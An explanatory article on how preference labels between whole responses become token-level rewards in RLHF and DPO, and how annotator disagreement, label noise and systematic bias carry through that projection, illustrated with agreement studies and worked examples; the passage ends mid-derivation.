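# What happens to annotator disagreement, label noise and bias when whole-response preferences become token-level judgments

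## How does a preference between two responses become a judgment on single tokens?

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, which makes it good at continuing text but not especially good at answering people. To turn it into an assistant, they usually add a stage of training on preferences. People choose the better of two answers to the same request, and the training makes answers like the chosen ones more likely. The original version of this stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

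Annotators choose between whole responses. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so training can make a response more likely only by making some of its tokens more likely. Training therefore has to convert a preference between whole responses into numbers for individual tokens. Any procedure that does this is a *projection*. Annotators' choices also reflect their mistakes, differences in taste and shared prejudices, which go through the projection too.

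### One preference pair

The process starts with a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label for the response that the annotator preferred. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes in unusual detail how such pairs were collected. The researchers took posts from Reddit, gathered several summaries of each (most by models, some by the person who wrote the post), and sent them two at a time to paid labelers. The instructions listed six qualities, including accuracy, clarity and style, and gave more weight to those near the top of the list, but set no hard and fast rules for trading one quality against another. The labelers therefore weighed the qualities in their heads and recorded only the result. Usually a single labeler judged each pair.

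Other projects build preference pairs differently. To train InstructGPT, OpenAI's predecessor to ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had about 40 contractors rank four to nine responses to each prompt (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). A ranking of nine responses gives 36 pairs. A model can also replace the human annotator. In *Se-DPO*, Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) used one model to write five responses to each prompt and a second to score them, then kept the highest- and lowest-scoring responses as a pair.

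In an example adapted from *PORT* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a user asks for the capital of Australia. Response A is "The capital of Australia is Canberra." Response B is "Oh, that's Sydney, mate!" An annotator picks A.

Suppose an annotator prefers a formal response that names Canberra as Australia's capital to a chatty one that names Sydney and uses the word "mate". The label is one bit, and it doesn't show whether the annotator chose on the facts or didn't know the capital and disliked "mate", because the correct city and the formal tone are in the same response. A second pair, with a chatty response naming Canberra and a formal one naming Sydney, could separate the two reasons, but preference data seldom contains such a matched pair for any given question.

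### Scores for whole responses

The classical use of these labels is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number for how good the response is. To build one, developers take a language model, remove the layer that outputs next-token probabilities, and put in a layer that outputs a single score. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices, and nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses, then

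P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a 50% chance of choosing A. If A's score is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 3, the chance is 95%. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) compares this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change the predictions.

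Training then adjusts the reward model to assign high probability to the choices annotators made. When an annotator chose A over B, the loss, which training minimizes, is −log σ(r(A) − r(B)). It is large when the reward model scores B above A and close to zero when the model scores A far above B.

When A leads by 1, the formula predicts that 27% of labels will go to B, whether because annotators sometimes slip or because 27% of them prefer B. It doesn't account for a constant rate of carelessness, since the predicted chance of a label going to the lower-scoring response shrinks towards zero as the gap grows. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of any choice at 95%.

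Developers then score the language model's responses with the reward model and use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely. The reward model scores each response only once, at the end of the text.

A single score for a whole response is a weak guide to training, which is the main reason developers want token-level signals. If a 500-token answer contains one bad sentence, it gets one lowish number, and the algorithm has to work out over many samples which tokens lowered the score. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) notes that such sparse rewards are known to be hard for reinforcement learning in general. *On-Policy Distillation*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, makes the same complaint in terms of information, saying that each training episode provides a fixed number of bits, however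 many tokens the model wrote. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) likewise attributes the bottleneck to the single number at the end rather than to reinforcement learning itself. When Chan and colleagues spread the final score over the tokens, training became faster and more stable, but the annotator supplied no more information than before. The extra detail came from the reward model's internal weights for how much each token counts towards the score, and those weights may not match the annotator's reasons.

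### The sum over tokens

In direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the reward model, token-level scores no longer appear optional. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) derives the method algebraically from the RLHF objective.

RLHF as usually practised maximizes the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, which is a frozen copy of the language model from before the preference stage. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. Write π(y) for the probability that the model in training gives to a response y, and π_ref(y) for the probability under the reference model. The best possible trade-off between reward and drift has a known form:

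π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Nobody can compute Z in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so it cancels as soon as Bradley-Terry takes the difference of the two scores. What remains is the DPO loss for a pair in which the annotator preferred A:

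loss = −log σ( β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − β log(π(B)/π_ref(B)) )

The expression inside σ is the *margin*, the score of the response labelled better minus the score of the other. The language model now acts as its own reward model. Its score for a response is β times the log of the ratio of the response's current probability to its probability when training began.

And that score is a sum. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on the tokens before it, and the log of a product is a sum of logs. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of A, then

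β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) = Σₜ β log( π(aₜ | prompt and earlier tokens) / π_ref(aₜ | prompt and earlier tokens) ).

Each term on the right belongs to one token. It is positive if training made that token more likely at its position and negative if training made it less likely. These terms are token-level rewards, so fitting a whole-response label with DPO assigns a reward to every token in both responses, even if no one intended it to.

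The annotator's preference constrains only the total reward, not how it is divided among tokens. Below are two invented sets of token-level rewards that two different trained models might produce for the Canberra pair.

| Piece of text | Model that learned the city | Model that learned the tone |
|---|---|---|
| A: "The capital of Australia is" | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| A: "Canberra" | +0.5 | 0.0 |
| B: "Oh, that's" | 0.0 | −0.2 |
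| B: "Sydney" | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| B: "mate!" | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Margin (A minus B) | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Both models have a margin of 1, so they assign the same 73% probability to the annotator's choice and have the same loss on this pair. But one has learned some geography, while the other has learned to avoid "mate" and will do so even in conversations unrelated to Australia. Only other pairs in the data or what the model already knew could pull training towards the first.

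DPO does not distinguish between the city and the filler. At the first training step the model and its reference are identical, so all token-level rewards are zero. The update pushes the log-probability of every token in A upward with the same coefficient, β/2, and that of every token in B downward with the same coefficient, so "Canberra" gets no more weight than "The". The probabilities can still move by different amounts. After "The capital of Australia", for example, the word "is" was probably already near certain and has little room to rise. Zhao and colleagues object to this uniform treatment because one wrong fact can flip a label, while filler words rarely affect anyone's judgment.

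There is some evidence that token-level rewards can still be accurate when the labels cover only whole responses. In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) trained a model with DPO on the Reddit summaries and gave it a correct summary of a post about a job offer. They then changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. The token-level rewards changed at the two false details and stayed about the same elsewhere, although the model had only seen labels on whole summaries. This is encouraging, but it rests on inspecting a few examples by eye, and Rafailov and colleagues called for a larger study. The rewards can also shift during training. Zhao and colleagues tracked them through a DPO run and found limited overlap between the tokens with the largest rewards early on and those with the largest rewards at the end, even though the labels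 had not changed. A token-level reward of this kind therefore describes a model at some point in its training and only indirectly reflects what an annotator thought.

Methods other than DPO work the same way. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of one- to two-second clips of video games and simulated robots. They gave each moment in a clip its own reward and applied Bradley-Terry to the sums. Robotics researchers still do this, as in *PrefO2O* (2026). These methods all rest on the assumption that enough comparisons of wholes will determine the values of the parts.

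### What can stand behind an unexpected label

Suppose the label on the Canberra pair is B. This may or may not be an error, and the possible explanations call for different treatment.

It could be *label noise*. The annotator knows that the capital is Canberra, but reads too fast or hits the wrong button. Given the same pair and a little more time, the annotator would choose A. The *flip rate* is the probability that a label is reversed in this way.

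The preference for B could reflect *disagreement*. Another annotator also notices that Sydney is wrong, but picks B because they think a chat companion should above all sound like a person. They would pick B again tomorrow. Those priorities may be strange for a geography question, but the label records them correctly. Stiennon and colleagues published a more natural case, in which a bride-to-be had written about her dread of shopping for a wedding dress without her mother. One summary wrongly stated that she had doubts about trying on dresses, while the other was accurate but missed the main point of the post. Four labelers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one, and it is hard to call either group mistaken.

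*Systematic bias* is an error that leans the same way across many labels. For example, an annotator might mark down chatty or regional English wherever it appears. On the Canberra pair, this annotator picks A, as a careful fact-checker would, so the label looks right and the bias goes unnoticed. If the tones were swapped, so that the Canberra answer included "mate" and the Sydney answer was formal, the same annotator would pick Sydney. Noise tends to cancel over many labels, but systematic bias doesn't.

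Disagreement, noise and bias are not always easy to separate. A taste for formal prose is a legitimate preference when style is the question, but a bias when it stands in for a judgment about truth or about the kind of person who talks that way. No statistic can determine which it is. Much of the technical literature doesn't distinguish the three. Zhu and colleagues, for example, list annotator disagreement, ambiguous pairs and labeling errors together as sources of noise, and define the flip probability as the chance that the *true* ordering of two responses is reversed. That definition works well for the capital of Australia but less well for the wedding summaries, where it is doubtful that a true ordering exists. An early study of preference training, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), already acknowledged that its comparisons had no unambiguous ground truth,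 especially when the two texts were similar.

Telling disagreement, noise and bias apart requires extra labels. Asking the same annotator twice reveals noise, and asking several annotators reveals disagreement, after accounting for noise. Detecting a bias requires matched pairs, like the one with the swapped tones. A dataset with one label per pair allows none of these checks.

### Percentage agreement and kappa

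When a project collects several labels for the same pair, the simplest summary is *percentage agreement*, the share of cases in which two annotators give the same label. It makes annotators look more reliable than they are, because two people who chose between A and B by tossing coins would still agree half the time.

*Cohen's kappa* corrects for this. If p is the observed agreement and c is the agreement to expect from chance alone, then

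kappa = (p − c) / (1 − c).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time in the main evaluation. If both annotators choose each side about half the time, chance agreement is 0.5, and kappa is (0.73 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.46, a little under halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to more than two annotators, and alpha can also be computed when some labels are missing.

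Neither figure identifies the cause of the shortfall. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each annotator independently gets it wrong 16% of the time. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.84² + 0.16², or about 73%. If instead nobody makes mistakes but 16% of people sincerely prefer the other response on every pair, two annotators drawn at random also agree about 73% of the time. Correcting the labels would remove errors from the first dataset but erase a minority's opinion from the second. Shared bias makes the figures even harder to interpret because it raises agreement. If all the annotators mark down "mate", they will agree more often and kappa will go up.

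## Do annotators agree on whole responses, and on their parts?

In most studies, two people who compare the same pair of texts pick the same one roughly 60% to 75% of the time. The 73% that Stiennon and colleagues measured on Reddit summaries is near the top of that range. When people mark the passages they think are good or bad, they usually agree much less. Developers mostly measure agreement on whole responses, but it would help to measure it on passages and words too, because a projection produces scores for those.

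### Whole responses

In *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023), four annotators compared 500 pairs of answers from Alpaca-7B, a small language model. The majority vote of three annotators served as the reference label, and the fourth annotator's agreement with it was 62.7%. Annotators could also call a pair equal, and "equal" against a definite choice counted as half an agreement. This scoring is generous, since an annotator who always answered "equal" would score at least 50%.

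Bansal and colleagues also collected ratings of single answers on a scale from 1 to 7 and worked out which answer in each pair the ratings favored. The result differed from the annotators' direct choice in 58% of the human comparisons. Ties inflate this figure, because "equal" in one format and a narrow preference in the other count as a conflict. But the researchers also found cases in which annotators rated the denser answer higher, then preferred the more accurate one when they saw the two side by side. If the format of the question changes which qualities people attend to, it presumably also changes which words matter to them.

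Agreement also depends on what annotators are judging. In *RMB*, a benchmark for reward models (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), student annotators agreed 70% of the time on which answer was more helpful and 86% on which was more harmless. If annotators chose each side about equally often, those figures correspond to kappas of 0.40 and 0.72. Before choosing, the annotators read lists, written by GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, of the key features of a good answer and picked the five they thought most important, which probably pushed them towards the same criteria. But the researchers had removed pairs with a large gap in quality, so the remaining choices were harder than average.

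Expertise doesn't seem to eliminate disagreement. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators*, asked six expert annotators to compare a professional's translation with GPT-4's for 40 texts. Pairs of experts agreed on the winner 62% of the time on average. The highest agreement for any pair was 82.5%, and two pairs agreed 50% of the time.

Some datasets use a single AI model as the annotator. In *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 scored about 256,000 responses on four qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness. Such a dataset contains no disagreement between annotators, but its labels can still be wrong or vary between runs. To limit this variation, Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 score all four responses to an instruction together.

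### The same person three days later

Some of the disagreement between people may come from individuals judging inconsistently. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of this. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, and only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about them. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. They chose the same answer in 73.9% of the 46 pairs where they had originally called it "much better", and in 58.6% of the 29 where they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, that gap could easily be due to chance.

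If each person has a fixed preference on every pair and all mismatches are random slips, 68% self-agreement implies a flip rate of 20%, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Two different people with identical preferences and that flip rate would also agree 68% of the time, about as often as people agree in the studies above. Label noise alone could therefore produce most of the disagreement in those studies.

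The 20% is not a safe estimate for other datasets, though. Ten people is a very small sample, and even if the 75 comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 57% to 79%. Some participants may have changed their minds, and a switch to "about the same" counted as a mismatch. The choices also depended on whether people like an assistant that brings up their personal details, and that preference could be unusually likely to change.

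### Five scores for one pair of highlights

Agreement on whole responses can be measured by counting how often two annotators pick the same one, but there is no equally obvious thing to count for parts of responses. Suppose one annotator highlights words 41 to 50 of a 100-word response as bad, and another highlights words 46 to 55. They share five words, but it is unclear how much agreement that represents.

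| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Highlights with identical boundaries | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa, word by word | 0.44 |
| F1 score, word by word | 0.50 |
| Percentage agreement, word by word | 90% |
| Highlights that overlap at all | 100% |

The F1 score is twice the number of words both people marked, divided by the sum of their individual word counts, so here it is 10/20. Percentage agreement is far higher because it also counts the 85 words neither person marked. Kappa is much lower than percentage agreement because it corrects for chance, and two people who each marked a tenth of the text at random would already agree on 82% of the words.

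All five figures are correct, but annotators can look very poor or excellent depending on which one a study reports. None of the five can be compared directly with an agreement rate for whole responses.

### Highlights on chatbot answers

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) provides the most direct evidence, because the same people judged whole answers and their parts. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, gave to difficult questions about a document, such as a news article or a Wikipedia page. They highlighted passages they liked or disliked and ticked reasons from a list based on a pilot study. They also chose the better answer. All four annotated a shared set of 100 items.

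CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators chose between answers with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.47, close to the 0.46 implied by the 73% agreement in Stiennon and colleagues' study. CH-Wang and colleagues called their annotators' agreement on exact spans, and on the reasons for them, "negligible".

Identical boundaries are the strictest measure of agreement in the table above, and the highlights were long. The dataset's 1,448 highlights covered about 115,000 words, an average of about 80 each. Two people who object to the same claim will rarely start and end an 80-word highlight at the same places. Even one annotator's highlight, at that length, doesn't single out particular tokens.

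CH-Wang and colleagues give another reason not to treat the mismatch as conflict. Their instructions didn't require annotators to mark every good or bad passage, so someone who left a passage unmarked might still accept a colleague's mark on it. They therefore regard the variation as information about the range of human preferences. This is reasonable, but the study didn't ask annotators whether they accepted each other's marks. Optional marking also makes it harder to turn highlights into token-level rewards. If an unmarked passage may be good, bad or overlooked, then giving its tokens a reward of zero invents a judgment that no annotator made.

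### Did the highlights improve training?

The highlights did help, although CH-Wang and colleagues used them to guide revisions and never converted them to token-level rewards. The model received one annotator's highlights and reasons and rewrote its answer one disliked passage at a time, from left to right. Consecutive versions formed preference pairs, with the later version preferred. The 277 annotated answers produced 1,303 such pairs.

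The researchers trained several copies of the model on different kinds of pairs. Four human judges then made 263 comparisons of the copies' answers to 40 new prompts. The results are Elo ratings, the chess-style scores from the previous section. The intervals below are for each model's *difference* from the best model.

| Training data | Elo rating | 95% interval for difference from best |
|---|---|---|
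| None (original model) | 1383 | −305 to −71 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on final revisions only | 1377 | −310 to −70 |
| Ordinary A/B pairs | 1465 | −247 to −4 |
| Original answer and its first edit | 1525 | −183 to +52 |
| Original answer and its final revision | 1612 | −155 to +52 |
| Stepwise edits, cut down to 277 pairs | 1620 | −120 to +105 |
| All 1,303 stepwise edits | 1634 | (best model) |

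The model trained on stepwise edits rated 169 Elo points above the one trained on ordinary A/B pairs, which on the usual scale means it would win about 73% of comparisons between them. The interval for this gap only just excludes zero. In 2,898 comparisons by an automated judge, the gap was larger and clearer, with ratings of 1376 for A/B pairs and 1629 for stepwise edits.

The two models differed in more than their feedback. Before preference training, only the stepwise model went through supervised fine-tuning to imitate the final revisions. It also had nearly five times as many pairs and used a different loss function. The first two differences seem to have mattered little, since supervised fine-tuning alone gained nothing and cutting the stepwise pairs to 277 lowered the score by only 14 points. But the revised answers were probably better than anything in the A/B pairs, since the model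 wrote them in response to an annotator's complaints.

The final revision differs from the original answer in many passages, so a pair made of the two doesn't isolate the effect of any single highlight. Training on those pairs still gave a rating of 1612, statistically indistinguishable from 1634. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from having good revisions to learn from, and knowing which change addressed which complaint may add little.

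The method also did not require annotators to agree, because each chain of revisions followed one person's highlights. A developer could use it to train a better model without knowing whether a second annotator would have objected to the same passages.

The highlights also took little extra time. The full procedure averaged 455 seconds per pair of answers, 9% more than the 419 seconds for a simple A/B choice. Annotators had to read two long answers carefully either way.

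### Would annotators accept each other's marks?

Researchers in machine translation have run the check that CH-Wang and colleagues' reply calls for. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) worked at Google with professional translators who use Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM). An annotator highlights each error in a translation and assigns it a category and severity, and the translation's score is a weighted sum of its errors.

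After the translators had marked a set of news translations, they reviewed finished sets of marks. Some were their own and some were a colleague's, and the researchers didn't tell them which. They could delete, change or add marks. The ranges below cover Chinese to English and English to German.

| What reviewers did, as a share of the original marks | Own marks | A colleague's marks |
|---|---|---|
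| Kept unchanged | 81–83% | 62–67% |
| Changed | 6–8% | 12–13% |
| Deleted | 10–11% | 21–25% |
| Added new ones | 30–41% | 55–59% |

Reviewers deleted no more than a quarter of their colleagues' marks and added more than twice as many as they deleted. They also added many marks when reviewing their own work, so a single pass evidently misses a lot. These results largely support the idea that a missing mark isn't a rejection.

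Reviewers kept some marks only out of deference. Riley and colleagues planted fake errors, labelled as major, on random stretches of one or two tokens that none of the three original translators had marked. Reviewers left 13% of the fakes untouched in Chinese to English and 25% in English to German. One reviewer left 79%, though most left far fewer. People therefore probably agree with somewhat fewer of a colleague's marks than they keep.

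Reviewing also left most of the mismatch. Riley and colleagues measured overlap with an F1 score over single characters, giving half credit when two translators marked the same character but disagreed on the severity. The score between two translators was about 0.31 to 0.35 before any review, and 0.36 to 0.39 after both sets of marks had been reviewed. So people accept most of what a colleague has marked, but two independent sets of marks still differ quite a bit after review.

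The researchers also checked whether the marks led to the same verdicts on whole translations. Comparing a translator's totals for two translations of the same text gives a verdict of better, worse or equal. Two translators' totals gave the same verdict 53% to 58% of the time before review, and 57% to 66% once both sets of marks had been reviewed. These figures are higher than the F1 scores, but chance agreement is also higher, since guessing among three verdicts would do fairly well, while random highlights on a mostly correct text would hardly overlap. Two translators can also reach the same verdict without marking the same words, because they can find different faults in a bad translation and both score it lower.

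### Marking the same text twice

People are much less consistent when they can't see their earlier marks, as they could in the review experiment. In *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024), experienced MQM annotators marked the same translations again after two months. Only 29.3% of errors overlapped with an error from the other round, even though a single shared character counted as an overlap. The figure fell to 11.6% when the severity and category also had to match.

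The same people were more consistent about whether a passage contained an error than about exactly where the error was. When they had marked something in a passage before, they did so again about 62% of the time. Some of this difference is automatic, because two marks are more likely to fall in the same passage than on the same phrase. But a training method that uses the exact location of each mark will depend on the less consistent judgment.

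Kocmi and colleagues also compared these annotators with another professional group that had used the same scheme on the same translations. The overlap between the groups was 50.2%, even higher than the annotators' overlap with themselves. This is because the other group marked 3.37 errors per passage, compared with 0.53 for these annotators, so a mark had a good chance of overlapping one of theirs by accident.

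The difference in the number of errors is more worrying than the overlap. Both groups were professionals, but one found more than six times as many errors as the other, which the researchers attribute mainly to differences between the annotators. A model that learned token-level scores from the stricter group would penalize a lot of text that the other group found acceptable, even if the two groups ranked the translations in much the same order.

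### A study where the parts look more reliable

Yan and colleagues got what looks like the opposite result in the main part of their study. After the experts failed to agree on whole translations, the researchers hired annotators to mark errors under MQM. Krippendorff's alpha for the spans averaged 0.555, while Cohen's kappa for whole segments averaged only 0.321. Alpha was higher in all eight tasks. Yan and colleagues also computed both statistics for two older sets of English-to-German annotations, and found an alpha of about 0.46 to 0.50 and a kappa of about 0.21 to 0.23.

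This doesn't show that people agree more on the parts of a translation than on the whole. If one annotator marks a serious mistranslation, and another marks the same mistranslation plus a misplaced comma, their highlights nearly coincide. But their totals for the sentence differ, and Cohen's kappa in its usual form counts any difference as full disagreement. Alpha can give partial credit, but its value depends on how the researcher counts partial overlaps and unmarked text. In the 100-word example, such choices moved the result from 0% to 100%. The whole-segment figure also measures agreement on the quality of one translation, not on a preference between two.

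Training probably helped as well. Before working independently, the annotators twice practised on ten groups of translations, received feedback and revised the points on which they differed. Two more experts later reviewed the annotations. Yan and colleagues credit this process for the favorable agreement. It shows that people can learn a shared convention for marking translation errors, which can at least be checked against a source text. It is less clear that they could learn one for marking which words make a chatbot's answer pleasant to read.

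### The same label for different reasons

Annotators who have the same reasons in mind could still highlight different parts of a text through carelessness. To check for this, researchers have to ask annotators for their reasons. The best evidence of this kind comes from *textual entailment*, a task in which people read a short text and a statement, then decide whether the statement is probably true, is probably false or could be either.

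Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023), in *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanations*, collected labels for 122 such items from at least ten people each. Annotators also explained their answers and highlighted the most important words. Krippendorff's alpha for the highlighted words was 0.22 across all annotators and only slightly higher, between 0.25 and 0.31, among those who had given the same label. Jiang and colleagues cite Sullivan and colleagues (2022), who studied whether texts express positive or negative feelings. Annotators in that study agreed almost perfectly on the label, but alpha for their highlights was only about 0.3.

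The written explanations show that annotators sometimes choose the same label for different reasons. In one item, a speaker complains about being sick of winter, when everything looks dead, and the statement is "I'm so sick of summer." Two annotators called the statement false, one because the speaker was talking about winter and the other because someone who hates dead foliage probably loves summer. Jiang and colleagues found such differences in 16 of the 122 items.

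Annotators can also highlight the same words and choose different labels. In another item, the text mentions a metaphor and the statement calls it a simile. Three annotators highlighted exactly those two words but gave three different labels, because they had different ideas about how metaphors and similes are related. Even a perfect record of which words mattered to them would not have shown which label each one chose.

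Some of the disagreement came from sloppy highlighting. The software let annotators drag a highlight over a whole clause, and on average their explanations mentioned only 57% of the words they had highlighted. Their reasoning therefore differed somewhat less than the low alphas suggest.

Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, avoided this problem by comparing the explanations directly. They sorted the explanations into eight kinds of reasoning, such as noting that the text doesn't mention something, or inferring something from background knowledge. They used Jiang and colleagues' data and a second dataset, VariErr, with four annotators from each.

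| How the four annotators' labels fell | Same kind of reasoning, Jiang and colleagues' data | Same kind of reasoning, VariErr |
|---|---|---|
| All four the same | 62% | 76% |
| Three and one | 56% | 60% |
| Two and two | 60% | 56% |
| Two, one and one | 54% | 50% |

The percentages are for pairs of annotators and are not corrected for chance agreement. In Jiang and colleagues' data, two people from a unanimous group were hardly more likely to give the same kind of reason than two people from a group that had split three ways. The link between unanimity and shared reasoning was stronger in VariErr, but a quarter of the pairs in unanimous groups still gave different kinds of reasons. The categories are also broad, so two explanations in the same category can rest on different words.

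Some of the variation comes from annotators' individual habits. One of the four annotators in Jiang and colleagues' data relied on inferences from background knowledge in 54% of explanations, while two others did so in 20% or less. Collecting more labels from the same annotators wouldn't average out these habits.

Hong and colleagues also found that people who used the same kind of reasoning usually gave the same label, while people who gave the same label were less likely to share the reasoning. Projection has to work in the harder direction, inferring the reasons from the label. These were entailment labels rather than preferences, but a preference between two long answers can depend on many more qualities than the truth of one sentence, so there is little reason to expect the reasons behind it to be easier to recover.

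### Steps in a solution

People can agree almost perfectly on where the first mistake is in a step-by-step solution. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, had annotators look for it in solutions by a language model. At least three people checked each solution, and none had specialist knowledge. On four tasks, including arithmetic and sorting words alphabetically, Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.979 and 0.998. In one solution, the model was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step, which anyone reading carefully would notice.

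These conditions are about as favorable to agreement as they could be. The researchers chose the tasks partly because mistakes in them would be unambiguous. The solutions were already divided into steps, so nobody had to decide where a mistake began and ended. Annotators also stopped at the first wrong step, so they didn't have to judge later steps that followed correctly from an earlier error.

Agreement falls when the subject is harder. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LSR-Ben*, used the same first-mistake rule on solutions to problems in science and logic, with an average of 13.7 steps. Trained annotators with bachelor's degrees checked them, three to a solution. All three agreed on 76.4% of the solutions in the final dataset. (The separate figures for the nine subjects run from 72.0% to 92.1% and average about 81%, so the overall figure may contain a slip.)

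That rate was measured after discussion, so it doesn't show how often the annotators agreed independently. When the three annotators differed, each saw the others' answers and reasons and could change their mind or argue back, for up to two rounds. The researchers then discarded solutions on which all three still disagreed, and those with a wrong final answer in which the annotators found no wrong step. Together, these made up about 15% of the data. Among the remaining solutions, unanimity can't have been more common before discussion than after it, and may have been much less common.

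Even so, three out of three people choosing the same step from about a dozen is far better agreement than any of the highlight studies found. A shared division into steps and a precise instruction both help, but it helps most that whether a step is valid is usually a matter of fact. None of these advantages applies to a preference between two pieces of advice or two wedding speeches. Even in mathematics, the location of the first mistake doesn't determine how much credit each correct step deserves.

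### Does agreement on a response justify a single set of token scores?

On this evidence, agreement on whole responses usually doesn't show agreement on their parts. A preference constrains only the total score of each response, even when a hundred annotators share it. The studies of entailment suggest that those annotators may also have had different reasons for their choice.

Annotators can agree poorly on highlights without having incompatible scores. Riley and colleagues' translators kept nearly two thirds of their colleagues' marks unchanged, so many of the differences between their first attempts came from omissions. Pooling several people's marks may therefore give a fuller record of translation errors, while one set of marks is enough for the first wrong step in a piece of arithmetic.

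None of these studies tested whether people who prefer the same chatbot answer also accept most of each other's highlights. CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators chose between answers and highlighted passages but didn't review each other's highlights. Riley and colleagues' translators reviewed each other's marks, but on translations. A developer could reasonably combine the highlights if annotators who preferred the same answer accepted most of them, but if they rejected them, the combined scores would reflect priorities that no annotator holds.

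## What must be assumed to split one preference across tokens?

Since a preference constrains only the total score of each response, the same label fits many different sets of token scores. Suppose a response has four segments and a total score of 2. Here are three of the infinitely many ways to divide that total:

| Split | Segment 1 | Segment 2 | Segment 3 | Segment 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
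| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 |
| One good segment | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Good start, then a mistake | 3 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

More labels alone don't determine how to divide a response's total score across its tokens. In the Canberra example, even a matched pair that separates the city from the tone only gives information about the totals of more responses, and each total can still be divided in many ways. Any method that outputs token scores has to assume how to divide the total, and different assumptions give different scores for the same labels.

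### Changes that no preference label can detect

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a family of changes to a reward called *potential-based shaping*. A potential, written Φ, is any function that assigns a number to a prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens written so far. If sₜ is the prefix before token aₜ and sₜ₊₁ is the prefix after it, shaping replaces the reward r with

r′(sₜ, aₜ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + Φ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ).

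In the sum over a whole response, each intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. If Φ is zero for every finished response, the total changes only by Φ of the prompt. Both responses in a pair share the prompt, so the margin between them stays the same.

For example, potentials of 2.5, 1, 0.5 and 0 after the four segments turn the even split into the third one. The first segment's reward becomes 0.5 + 2.5 = 3, and the second's becomes 0.5 + 1 − 2.5 = −1.

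In text, any redistribution of reward across tokens that preserves every complete response's total is a form of shaping. A prefix can be reached only by writing its tokens in order. So if two sets of token rewards give every complete response the same total, the running sum of their differences depends only on the prefix, and that sum is a potential that turns one set into the other. We could not tell which set is right even with unlimited whole-response labels.

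Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping does not change the optimal policy, which here means the best rule for choosing the next token. Rafailov and colleagues extended this to preferences, showing that the shaped reward also predicts the same choices between responses. The guarantee holds only if the potential depends only on the prefix, and if training counts later rewards at full value or includes the discount in the shaping term. Training must also reach the optimum, which real training runs seldom do.

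Two equivalent rewards can lead to different models in practice. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compared a reward with a shaped version of it in 100 simulated grid worlds. A standard learning algorithm needed less experience with the shaped version, even though both rewards had the same optimal behavior. A badly chosen split across tokens could presumably slow learning.

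Shaping also changes what an auditor would conclude from the token scores. An auditor looking for the weak point of the four-segment response would pick segment 2 under the third split and find nothing wrong under the even split, but the labels don't support either conclusion.

### The split that DPO chooses

Rafailov and colleagues worked out which of the possible splits DPO's token-level rewards correspond to. For a model that has reached the optimum,

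β log( π(aₜ | sₜ) / π_ref(aₜ | sₜ) ) = r(sₜ, aₜ) + V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

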